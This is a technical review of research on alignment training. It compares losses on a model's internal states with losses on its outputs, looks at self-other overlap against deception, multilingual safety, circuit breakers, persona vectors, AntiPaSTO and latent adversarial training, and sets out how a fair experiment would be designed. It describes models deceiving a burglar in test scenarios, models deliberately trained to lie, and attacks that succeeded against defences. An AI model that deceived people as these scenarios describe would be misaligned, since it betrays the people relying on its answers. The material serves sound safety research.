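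For the ICLR version, Pogoncheff and Beyeler added a test closer to alignment, in which they combined BIRD with DPO to make language models safer. According to a third-party summary, Papernotes' *BIRD*, the share of safe answers rose from 65.5 percent with DPO alone to 71.3 percent with both in a model of 135 million parameters, and from 86.6 to 88.4 percent in one of 360 million. The teacher was a small safety classifier that DPO alone had no access to, so the gain may come from the classifier's extra information about safety as much as from the use of internal states. Giving DPO the classifier's judgments as extra preference labels would help separate these two effects.

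### Making two contexts produce the same states

A trainer without a teacher can use the model itself, in a context where it already behaves well. Take two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in something that should not matter:

$$L_{\text{internal}} = \lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x')\rVert^2$$

Activation consistency training uses a loss that penalises differences between a model's activations on a plain prompt and on the same prompt surrounded by distracting text. The model could easily minimise this loss by giving every prompt the same vector, but then it couldn't tell prompts apart. Trainers avoid this by keeping an output loss, holding the activations for one of the two prompts fixed, or not training for long.

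Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used this loss to try to reduce deception. They were inspired by empathy research in which unusually altruistic people showed more similar brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. In their test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a cheap item and another holds an expensive one. The model and Bob both want the expensive item, and Bob asks which room it is in. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception.

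In one prompt of each training pair, the model plans to steal an item and suggests a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the item and the model suggests a room to Bob. A LoRA adapter was trained to make the model's internal states on the two prompts more similar at one attention layer, with no loss term on the model's outputs. The rationale is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes Bob's case as it processes its own, it should not mislead Bob either.

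Deceptive answers fell from 73.6 percent to 17.3 in Mistral-7B, from 100 to 9.4 in Gemma-2-27B, and from 100 to 2.7 in CalmeRys-78B. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. General ability, measured by a standard chat benchmark, held steady in the smallest model and dropped by about 5 percent in the other two.

How well the effect generalised depended on the model. In a treasure hunt where the model could mislead a rival about the treasure's location, deception disappeared in the two larger models, Gemma and CalmeRys, but stayed above 99 percent in Mistral. In an escape-room scenario, Mistral still deceived in 59 percent of cases, Gemma in 7 percent and CalmeRys in under 1 percent.

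These results could also mean that the models merely learned to name the room with the expensive object. In the burglar scenario, that room is always the honest answer and also the one the model would choose for itself, so a model that named it every time would score perfectly. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob by asking where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it somewhere other than its actual location. The two smaller models were right every time and the largest 95 percent of the time. That rules out a complete merging of self and other, but a better test of honesty would be a scenario in which the true answer is the room with the cheap object.

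The only baseline was asking the model to be honest. It would have been easy to add an output-level baseline by training the same adapter on honest answers to similar prompts. In an online discussion of the paper, Vaiana told a critic that the aim was to establish whether the method could remove deception under those conditions, not whether it was better than other methods. That is a reasonable aim for a first paper, but without an output-level comparison the result is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

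### The same request in ten languages

Safety training in English often fails to carry over to languages with little text online. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, treat this as a problem of two contexts, or in their case ten. They translate each training prompt into ten languages, take the model's state at the last token of each version, pass it through a learned linear map and scale the result to length 1. The ten vectors become the columns of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{10}$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of ten perpendicular axes. The loss for one prompt is

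$$L_{\text{internal}} = -\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds. If all ten vectors point the same way, $\sigma_1$ is √10, or about 3.16, and the others are zero. With τ at 1, the loss is then 0.32. If the ten vectors are all perpendicular to one another, every singular value is 1 and the loss is 2.30. Bu and colleagues add this to an ordinary loss such as DPO, which they compute on English answers only.

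Qwen-2.5-7B trained with DPO in English gave safe answers 99 percent of the time in English but only 7 percent in Swahili and 17 percent in Kurdish. With the extra term, these rates were 99, 93 and 97 percent, and the mean over the ten languages rose from 66.4 to 95.9 percent. On a separate set of adversarial prompts in five languages absent from training, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.62 to 0.51 percent. Those five include Korean, Italian and Vietnamese, which the model already handled fairly safely, so this is weaker evidence about distant languages than the Swahili result would be if Swahili had been left out of training.

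DPO is an output-level baseline here. Comparing against it tests exactly whether the extra term helps, but doesn't fairly test where to put the loss, because DPO alone never saw the translated prompts. Bu and colleagues did compare two output-level methods that use several languages, MPO and SDRRL, which reached means of 65.5 and 70.3. But SDRRL seems to have damaged the model badly. English safety fell from 93 percent to 57, and the score on an English general knowledge test fell from 76 to 32. Bu and colleagues note that some baselines may do worse than their original papers reported because the quality of the training data differed. A closer comparison would give the model the same translated prompts and train it, through its token probabilities, to make the same decision on each.

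Two details complicate the idea that this loss acts on the inside of the model. First, Bu and colleagues apply it by default at the last layer, where an internal loss is hardest to distinguish from an output loss. When they tried other layers, safety improved with depth, but general ability across languages was best with a loss in the middle or later part of the network and dropped at the last layer. Second, the linear map is trained along with the model, so it could satisfy the loss by sending every input to one fixed vector, without any change to the model's states. The formula allows this, though the results suggest it didn't happen.

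### Pushing states along a direction

A direction $v$ for a trait gives the simplest internal target of all. The trainer rewards states for pointing along it:

$$L_{\text{internal}} = -\cos\bigl(h_\ell(x),\, v\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, so dropping the minus sign from the loss pushes states away from the direction instead. Representation tuning uses a similar loss to build an honesty direction into the weights. Other researchers replace the cosine with a probe's output.

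The best-known method that pushes away is circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It needs no single direction for harm. Each harmful example supplies its own, namely the state $h^0$ that the original model computes for it:

$$L = c_s \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h^0(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h^0(x_r)\rVert$$

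The examples $x_s$ contain harmful content and the examples $x_r$ are ordinary text. The loss turns states for harmful content until they are at right angles to their original direction, and holds all other states in place. During training the weight $c_s$ shrinks and $c_r$ grows. The loss sets no target for what the model writes once its states have turned, and the result is often gibberish or a broken-off answer. For baselines, Zou and colleagues used models that had learned to refuse through ordinary output training, including one trained on adversarial prompts. The comparison is therefore between defences that were trained on different data.

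Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, use directions during training in a way that looks backwards at first. To stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait such as sycophancy from flawed fine-tuning data, they add the direction *for* sycophancy to the model's states throughout fine-tuning:

$$L = -\log p_\theta\bigl(y \mid x,\ h_\ell \to h_\ell + \alpha v\bigr)$$

Chen and colleagues remove the added vector after training. During training, the vector pushed the model towards sycophantic answers, so the weights needed to change less to produce them. The loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the answers $y$, so the method trains the model's outputs while editing its internal states. Chen and colleagues include the natural baseline, which is the same fine-tuning without the added vector. They found that their method reduced the unwanted traits and preserved more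 general ability than steering the finished model did. Other researchers instead remove an unwanted direction during fine-tuning, which can also change how the model generalises, as Yang and Park mention in their review of related work.

### Honesty from two words

AntiPaSTO, which gets its signal from the words "honest" and "dishonest", applies its loss to the model's internal states. Clark made 800 paired prompts with these words, each stopping just before the model would answer. A pair's two states at the final token are about 95 percent the same. Subtracting the dishonest state from the honest one gives the reference direction $d$.

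The adapter that Clark trains has a dial with three settings: +1, −1 and 0, which is the original model. Let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes in the honest-minus-dishonest difference when the dial moves from 0 to +1 and to −1. At the centre of the loss is the quantity

$$a = \cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d)\,\frac{\lVert P\delta_+\rVert\,\lVert P\delta_-\rVert}{\lVert \delta_+\rVert\,\lVert \delta_-\rVert}$$

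where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies within a small set of relevant directions. Training makes $a$ as low as possible. It reaches −1 when one setting moves the difference straight along $d$, the other moves it straight back, and nothing moves anywhere else. If both settings push the same way, $a$ is positive.

A model could satisfy the internal term of the loss and lose the ability to write sentences, so Clark adds two constraints on the outputs. The first penalises the model if the probability shifted between tokens at any position exceeds $0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$, where $H$ is the original model's uncertainty there. Where the original model is certain of the next token, about 9.5 percent of the probability can move without penalty. The second requires the two settings to shift the model's preferences in opposite directions. Neither constraint adds to the loss once the model satisfies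 it, so most of the training signal comes from the internal term.

Since nobody labels the answers, training may make +1 either the honest setting or the dishonest one. Clark uses a small validation set to determine which, so the method still requires a little human judgement.

The test consists of 1,360 yes-or-no questions about everyday moral dilemmas, which are very different from the training prompts. The score rises when answers on honesty flip in the intended direction as the dial turns. It falls when they flip the wrong way, or when answers flip on 40 control questions about things like arithmetic and favourite colours. On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, and more elaborate prompts written by another language model scored 13.0. Adding an averaged direction to the states, with no training, scored zero.

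The raw figures behind the scores are less favourable to AntiPaSTO, which changed 29.9 percent of the answers about honesty and 47.0 percent of the answers to control questions. The control questions covered matters unrelated to honesty, such as opinions on blue and red, so the method changed more than the model's honesty. Simple prompting changed 10.0 and 13.4 percent respectively. Relative to the intended effect, the side effects of the two methods were similar, so AntiPaSTO's main advantage over a prompt is that its effect is stronger.

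It also beat both kinds of prompt on four of five other values, all except courage, though results varied a lot between random seeds. On larger models the default settings often failed. After some searching, Clark got good scores from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the best attempt scored 9.4, compared with 19.9 for simple prompting.

Clark did not train a baseline on outputs, so these results compare internal training with prompts and with untrained steering. The training prompts have no right answers, so Clark also did not run an in-distribution test, and the size of any generalisation gap is unknown.

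Clark's failed attempts may matter more for the hypothesis than the headline score. Several preference losses applied to hidden states, including DPO, a ranking loss and squared error, made the model's outputs collapse. Clark attributes this to the losses pushing in only one direction, with nothing to keep the text coherent. Every LoRA variant that Clark tried also failed, either learning nothing or lowering the loss without the intended effect. The final method instead uses an adapter that rotates the directions each weight matrix responds to. When Clark replaced this adapter with LoRA, the score in that set of runs fell from 21.4 to 1.0.

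Clark's 2024 repository uses roughly this recipe of preference pairs, a loss on hidden states and a LoRA adapter. In a later project, Clark found the simple versions hard to get working at all, and the version that did work relies on an unusual adapter and two constraints on outputs. These difficulties don't refute the repository's hypothesis, because the later project aimed to learn a control that works in both directions, without using labels. A one-way loss with a good constraint on coherence might still do well on labelled preferences.

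### Disturbing states while scoring outputs

Latent adversarial training has no target for the internal states. It disturbs them on purpose and trains the model to give good answers anyway. Write $f$ for the layers up to some point in the network and $g$ for the rest:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ L_{\text{output}}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\ y\bigr)$$

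For each example, an inner loop searches for the vector δ, no longer than ε, that most harms the answer when added to the internal state. The outer loop then changes the weights so that the model gives the right answer $y$ despite δ. This method combines features of output training and internal-state training, because the loss depends only on the text, but the text has to be right for all internal states within ε of the original.

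Latent adversarial training is attractive because the trainer doesn't have to anticipate the inputs that will cause trouble. An unforeseen prompt still has to act through the model's internal states, so a search over those states may find its effects even when a search over prompts would not. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared the method with ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the input. On image and text tasks, latent training usually did better both against unfamiliar attacks and on clean data. Ordinary adversarial training is a close output-level baseline, since both methods score outputs and differ in where the disturbance enters. Later attacks have succeeded against models defended this way, as they have against circuit breakers.

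In the toy model of refusal from the worked example, such a search can miss polite harmful requests. The training data put requests to refuse at the state (1, 1), meaning harmful and rude, and requests to answer at (0, 0). A polite harmful request is at (1, 0), exactly 1 away from each. Disturbances smaller than 1 never reach that point, while those large enough to reach it can do so from either state, so the training examples would push the model both to refuse and to answer there.

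They do affect the weights, however. A disturbance of size ε can move the refusal score by up to

$$\epsilon\sqrt{w_a^2 + w_b^2}$$

and among weights that add up to 1, this is smallest when they are equal. If pretraining had left the model at (0.8, 0.2), mostly attending to harm, latent adversarial training would pull it back towards (0.5, 0.5), because spreading the decision over both features makes it harder to disturb. A real network has far more than two features, and there the search may well land on something that matters. But the same pressure exists, and it favours decisions that rest on many cues at once, whether or not all of them are the right ones.

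## What would a fair test look like?

Several of the internal losses so far relied on extra material, such as translated prompts or a safety classifier. A fair test of Clark's hypothesis has to give both methods the same material and change only the loss.

### Five training runs

Suppose the training data are questions from confident users who have a capital city wrong, each with a preferred answer that corrects the user and a rejected answer that agrees. Starting from the same model and the same kind of adapter, the experimenter trains five versions:

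- **Plain DPO** on the preference pairs.
- **Internal training**, which is DPO plus a term that pushes internal states along a direction from agreeing to correcting. The experimenter finds the direction with some extra prompts, for example ones that contrast "honest" with "dishonest".
- **DPO with the extra prompts.** The model answers the same extra prompts under an instruction to be honest, and training teaches it to give those answers without the instruction.
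- **Anchored DPO**, which adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert h_\ell(x) - h^0_\ell(x)\rVert^2$, where $h^0$ is the original model's state. The penalty carries no information about honesty and only keeps the states near their original values.
- **Shuffled-direction training**, which is the same as internal training except that the direction is meaningless.

The test includes anchored DPO because staying close to the original model, a form of regularisation, can help by itself, as it did for one of the student models in Yang and Park's Pythia experiment.

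If the meaningless direction is chosen at random, it may have little to do with anything the model represents, because in a stream 4,096 numbers wide a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction. Researchers could build a stricter control by taking the real differences between preferred and rejected answers, flipping the sign of a random half, averaging them all and rescaling the average to the original direction's length. The resulting direction still comes from real answers but no longer separates good ones from bad.

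A purer version of internal training would drop the DPO term. That would be closer to the hypothesis as Clark states it, but the shuffled control could no longer learn the task, so the test would need a different comparison.

### What has to match

Each version, including plain DPO, should get the same number of tuning runs. DPO's β setting already controls how closely the model stays to the original, and a badly chosen β could make any alternative look good by comparison.

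The experimenter should also compare the versions when they are equally good at the training task. They could save each model at several points during training and compare the copies that get, say, 90 percent of familiar questions right. Plotting accuracy on unfamiliar questions against accuracy on familiar ones for the whole run is better, because which version does better may depend on where training stops.

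The test has to score what the models write or choose. Training on an internal loss will usually improve the internal measure it optimises, but that improvement is not evidence about how the model behaves.

Finally, the experimenter has to look for side effects on general ability and on other values. The data from Liu and colleagues would suit this well. They assembled 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values and generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. An experimenter could train on one value with all five methods and measure the effects on the other 65. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect that a test of empathy alone would have missed.

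### GENIES and its labels

GENIES is the obvious source of unfamiliar data, since Clark already uses it. Each of its 69 shifts pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing, and each example has an instruction, a better response and a worse one. Clymer and colleagues generated 24 of its 68 datasets entirely with ChatGPT and filtered them with GPT-4. They took 11 from existing work and combined existing and new material in the other 33.

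Six of the eight categories contain "extreme" shifts, where the target data is very different from the source data, such as a new subject or harder problems. The other two contain "probing" shifts, which test whether the model has learned a particular wrong rule. In one of these, the better response is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data, so a model that has learned to prefer short answers will fail.

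Methods may look at target examples only one at a time, and they may not generate much extra training data. The second rule matters a lot because, on most of the shifts where Clymer and colleagues tried it, replacing just 6 of 650 training examples with target examples completely changed how the model generalised. (The length shift was an exception, and the model still preferred short answers even when a tenth of the examples came from the target.) If the prompts used to find a direction include a few that resemble the target, those few could determine the result of the comparison, which is a strong reason to give DPO the same prompts.

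Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of 69 shifts for the final GENIES benchmark, partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. That makes the benchmark hard, but it also biases comparisons against fine-tuning, because another method with different weaknesses could look better on those 15 without being better across all 69. A fair test would use all 69, or choose among them without looking at how any of the methods did.

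The scoring can also mislead. GENIES measures improvement over a policy that picks whichever response the original model assigns the higher probability. On the length shift, this policy is wrong almost every time, so guessing at random counts as an improvement of 52 points. A method could get most of that improvement by removing the wrong rule from the model without teaching it the right one. Reporting plain accuracy next to the 50 percent expected from guessing avoids this problem.

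The quality of the datasets also varies. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with the labels 94 percent of the time on average, but only 61 percent on a dataset that asks which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes. One of Clark's early experiments used that dataset as its unfamiliar test.

A later experiment in wassname's repository trains on a set called `unhelpful_alpaca` and tests on one called `illegal_dont_help`. Interpreting the result requires knowing which answers these sets count as right. In `unhelpful_alpaca`, the right answer is evidently the unhelpful one. Picking the more probable response is right only 13.8 percent of the time, while a model trained on the set can reach 100 percent. Clark's model also scored only about 6 percent before training. For `illegal_dont_help`, the name suggests that the right answer is to refuse an illegal request.

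If so, a model could get both sets right by preferring the answer that doesn't help, and a method that made the model unhelpful more broadly would score higher on this shift. Adding harmless requests to the test, with the helpful answer counted as right, would reveal whether the model had just become unhelpful in general.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

A test can also use only questions on which the intended rule and the crude one disagree. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for moral values and matters of style. It gives a model a series of choices in which a user always prefers, for example, an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model must then predict what the same user will choose when the styles are swapped, so that the harm-avoiding tool is the informal one. The score is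 the share of these questions on which the model predicts that the user will choose the option with the same value as before.

The benchmark covers 11 values and 20 matters of style, in settings such as healthcare, finance and law. Each model answered 12,000 questions, each preceded by 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the material on people. Participants who knew which value a user preferred expected the user to choose the option with that value 91 percent of the time.

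The nine models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, followed the user's value 30 percent of the time, and all scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. More examples made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 25 percent, and telling them to generalise from the value raised it only to 33 percent. The models did best when the user's value was tradition, at 51 percent.

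These figures provide little evidence about output training itself, because the models were given the examples in the prompt rather than trained on them. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a next step. It would be easy to turn the user's choices into preference pairs, train all five versions on them, and test each with the styles swapped.

However, the user's choices fit a preference for formal language just as well as a preference for avoiding harm, so predicting by style isn't really a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. Differences between training methods may be more useful for the same reason. But if training damages a model so badly that it guesses, it would score 50 percent, well above the 30 percent average here, so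 the experimenter must also check that the model still predicts correctly when the styles are not swapped.

### How many questions?

Suppose internal training gets 60 percent of unfamiliar questions right and output training gets 50 percent, with 40 questions for each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary with a new sample of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.11$$

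or 11 percentage points. The observed gap is 10 points, so it is smaller than its own standard error. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32 points.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level, the experimenter needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.24 + 0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

questions per method.

The test can need fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Suppose that on 15 percent of the questions only the internally trained model is right, on 5 percent only the output-trained model is right, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. The variance per question then falls from 0.49 in the calculation above to 0.19, and about 150 questions are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing differences question by question, and calculating beforehand whether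 a test is large enough to detect the effect being studied.

Rewording the same 150 questions ten times does not give 1,500 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

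Testing many methods on many shifts will also make some differences look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How many models?

All of these calculations treat the two trained models as fixed, but the claim is about training methods, and the same method can produce a different model with a different random seed. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. With one seed per method, this variation alone gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of about 7 points, and adding more questions won't reduce it. Using five seeds per method reduces it to about 3 points. Clark's to-do list includes five seeds and models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which seems a reasonable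 minimum.

A test that varies only the fine-tuning seed still depends on a single pretrained model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. A comparison that starts from one copy could therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong. For small models, it is practical to start from several pretraining seeds, as Yang and Park did.

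Small models are also useful for deciding which methods to try on larger ones. Across the GENIES shifts, the accuracy of a LoRA-fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model correlated at 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter version and at 0.74 with that of a separate 3-billion-parameter model. But larger models generalised better only on the extreme shifts and showed no average improvement on the probing ones, so the experimenter should report the two kinds separately.

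### The best of hundreds of runs

An earlier version of wassname's repository lists a search of 183 to 363 trials for each method and ranks the methods by "best OOD score", their best score on out-of-distribution data. This ranking is not a fair way to compare the methods, even if every method gets the same number of trials, though it is a natural way to look for promising settings.

If 250 trained models all have a true accuracy of 50 percent and each is tested on 40 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 250 scores will be about 2.8 standard errors above the average, or around 72 percent, though that model's true accuracy is still 50 percent. With 1,000 questions per model, the best score would still be around 54 percent.

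An uneven search also biases the comparison. In Clark's table, completed trials range from 14 for one method to 321 for another. On a 40-question test, that difference alone would give the method with 321 trials a lead of about 9 points.

More questions would reduce the role of luck, but choosing settings by their score on the unfamiliar data would still turn those data into a validation set. A high score would then show that someone can tune the method for that particular shift, whereas the hypothesis is about tasks nobody has tuned for.

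The experimenter should divide the distribution shifts into two groups before starting, and write down which ones are reserved for testing and how the results will be analysed. They then use the first group to choose the settings, freeze everything, and run the models once on the reserved group. The reserved shifts should be of different kinds from the tuning shifts. Tuning on instructions in Spanish and then testing on answers in Spanish, for example, would be a weak test because the two shifts are so similar.

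### What each result would mean

Experimenters should check that the test can detect a difference at all before using it to compare the methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a design by Kaplan (2026) that included a null test, with no effect to find, and positive controls, with a known effect. The null test could compare two sets of plain DPO runs that differ only in their seeds. For the positive control, the experimenters could mix a few target examples into the training data on shifts where Clymer and colleagues found that this changes the outcome. A test that misses such a large effect is unlikely to detect a subtler one.

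The hypothesis gains support if internal training beats all four other versions on the reserved shifts, with equal accuracy on familiar data and no worse side effects. The result should hold across most seeds and model sizes. The gain should also appear on shifts where internal training scores clearly above chance, so that forgetting a bad rule can't explain all of it.

If internal training beats plain DPO but only matches anchored DPO, the experiment shows only that regularisation helps. The same is true if the shuffled direction works as well as the real one, since the content of the direction made no difference. If DPO with the extra prompts matches internal training, the gain came from the information in those prompts, which a trainer could have used without touching internal states.

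To refute the claim, an experimenter has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 3 points either way, and then show either that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range or that output training is ahead. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss one that exists. If the true difference is zero and exactly one of the two models is right on 20 percent of questions, the experimenter needs about 1,900 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing that the difference is within the range, before allowing for variation between seeds. The refutation would cover only the internal losses tested. Supporters could always propose another one, so it would help if they named the versions they consider strongest before the test begins.

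## What have direct comparisons found?

Several experiments come fairly close to this test by training the same model each way on much the same data, but their results conflict. Internal training generalised further in an experiment on honesty, a large study of moral judgements and some of Clark's own runs. In a comparison that used the same prompts for both methods, the two tied on sycophancy. On harmful requests, output training blocked far more attacks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

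### Clark's own results

The experiments in wassname's repository test the hypothesis as Clark states it, with DPO as the baseline. Write $h(y)$ for the trained model's states as it reads an answer $y$, and $h^0(y)$ for the original model's. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the simplest of Clark's internal losses is

$$L = \lVert h(y_l) - h^0(y_w)\rVert^2 + \lVert h(y_w) - h^0(y_w)\rVert^2$$

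One loss makes the rejected answer's states resemble the preferred answer's original states, and keeps the preferred answer's states where they were. Another loss, PrefVec, pushes the difference between the two answers' states along the preference direction, up to a limit. A ranking loss treats each state as a probability distribution and pulls the rejected answer's distribution towards the preferred answer's.

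All three losses compare states for text that the model reads, such as the two answers "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney". A model's state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so at "is", where the model has to choose a city, the state is the same for both answers and the preference direction is zero. The loss acts on the states after the city's name, so it can change the choice only indirectly, through the weights that compute the states at every token. The simplest loss even holds the state at "is" at its original value.

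For the first set of results, Clark trained TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 750 pairs of answers to maths problems from GENIES. The unfamiliar test was the Reddit dataset with the unreliable labels. Accuracy on that test was 1.006 times the untrained model's after DPO, and 1.063, 1.085 and 1.091 times after training with each of three internal losses.

If TinyLlama started at around 50 percent, a ratio of 1.091 means a gain of four to five percentage points, and that result comes from a single run. The DPO model may also have been trained for too long. Its accuracy rose by 4.6 percent on the training examples but only 1.4 percent on new maths problems, which suggests overfitting. With the internal losses, accuracy rose by about 1.5 percent on the training examples and between 0.7 and 2.1 percent on new problems. Clark's notes list tuning each method as still to do.

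A tuning search in the same repository produced a different ranking. DPO's best score on unfamiliar data was 1.276, and the best score for any purely internal loss was 1.229. DPO with its gradients restricted to the preference direction reached 1.279, about the same as plain DPO. The number of trials doesn't explain DPO's lead, since one version of PrefVec reached only 1.183 in 321 completed trials, compared with 248 trials for DPO. The simplest loss scored lowest, at 1.017 and 1.010 in its two versions, but these had only 14 and 28 completed trials. The best score from many trials is a poor guide to performance under a new distribution shift, but these scores do weaken the earlier result, because DPO no longer lagged once Clark had tuned it.

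The largest gaps are in a later version of wassname's repository, where Clark trained on `unhelpful_alpaca` and tested on `illegal_dont_help`. The untrained model scored 38.6 percent on the unfamiliar set. DPO lowered this to 21.5 percent, while five versions of PrefVec raised it to between 72.6 and 88.8 percent.

Internal training may have made the model unhelpful in general, which appears to score well on both sets. That would not explain why DPO, which taught the model to pick the unhelpful answer on 90 percent of new questions of the familiar kind, made it less likely to pick that answer when the request was illegal. The DPO-trained model had evidently learned something narrower than unhelpfulness. It had also learned the training task less completely than the PrefVec model, which got over 99 percent of the familiar questions right, so the two methods weren't compared at equal accuracy.

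A sixth version of PrefVec scored 15.7 percent on the unfamiliar set, lower than DPO. On new questions of the familiar kind, it scored 99.4 percent, the same as the version that scored 88.8 percent on the unfamiliar set. Judging by their labels, the two versions used the same transformation of the states and differed mainly in whether the loss measured an angle or the size of a projection. So with internal losses too, versions that score equally well on familiar questions can behave differently on unfamiliar ones, and a trainer with only the familiar data could not have told which of the two to use.

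Accuracy in these tables is how often the model picks the right one of two given answers, so it doesn't show whether the model can still write sensible text. This is a concern because Clark later found, with AntiPaSTO, that several preference losses on hidden states made outputs collapse.

### From true-or-false questions to conversation

*Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) tested whether training Llama 2 Chat, with 13 billion parameters, on true-or-false questions would make the open-ended answers it wrote more honest.

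To find an honesty direction, Ackerman showed the model factual claims with one of two personas. One prompt told the model to be honest no matter what, and the correct label followed. The other told it to be dishonest when that served it, and a wrong label followed. The average difference between the model's states in the two cases gave the direction $v$. Ackerman then trained the model on the same claims without the personas, using the loss

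$$L = 0.5 \cdot \frac{1 - \cos(h_\ell, v)}{2} + \mu L_{\text{token}}$$

The first term falls from 0.5 to 0 as the state turns from pointing against $v$ to pointing along it. Ackerman applied it in layers 11 to 17, at the line break before the model's answer. These are middle layers, where an internal loss is most likely to do something an output loss doesn't. The second term is the ordinary loss on the right letter, A or B. It has a small weight μ and is there to stop the text from degenerating. Ackerman trained the baseline model on the letters alone.

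Both models did almost perfectly on new claims of the familiar kind. The unfamiliar test had 41 prompts: 20 moral dilemmas and 21 situations where lying would be advantageous. In one of these situations, a travel agent on commission answers a customer's question about complaints against a resort. Two other language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged which of two answers was more honest. Ackerman showed them each pair in both orders and counted a tie if a judge's verdict changed with the order.

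Claude judged the internally trained model more honest on 25 of 41 prompts (61 percent) and the output-trained model more honest on 11 (27 percent), with 5 ties and a p-value of 0.04. If one prompt had gone the other way, the p-value would have been about 0.08. GPT-4's figures were 56 and 24 percent.

The evidence is stronger for training dishonesty. Ackerman also trained models to lie, either by reversing the direction in internal training or by rewarding the wrong letter in output training. Internal training again had the larger effect on conversation, with Claude judging the output-trained model more honest on 76 percent of prompts and the internally trained one on 12 percent (p < 0.001).

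Output training hardly changed the open-ended answers. On 30 percent of the moral dilemma prompts, Claude preferred the model trained to tell the truth, and on another 30 percent it preferred the original model. The training task may have taught the model little about honesty, because the original model already got most of the claims right. A model trained to lie could learn to give the wrong letter without learning anything about how to talk to a customer.

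The internal loss also used better information than the output loss, because only its direction reflected what the model associates with an honest or a dishonest persona. Ackerman's steering results suggest that this information mattered. Adding the direction to the original model, without training, shifted results the same way as internal training, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A fairer baseline would let the output loss use the persona prompts too.

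A smaller mismatch was that training with the internal loss changed only two kinds of attention matrix, which Ackerman selected after a search, while training with the output loss changed all the modules in the same layers. The internally trained models also seemed more sensitive than the original to small changes in a prompt. This could limit how well the method generalises, but 41 prompts are too few to tell how much it matters.

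### The same question with and without a cue

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gave both losses much more similar information. Each training example pairs a clean prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", with a wrapped prompt, such as "I think it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" The training aims to make the model respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one.

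Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, does this through outputs. The original model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give that answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

Activation consistency training, or ACT, matches the internal states instead:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\,t}\ \lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^0_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2$$

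The average covers every layer ℓ and every token $t$ in the ending that the two prompts share, which in this example is the whole question. Neither method needs a separate teacher or a direction from extra prompts. BCT trains on the model's answers, which ACT doesn't use.

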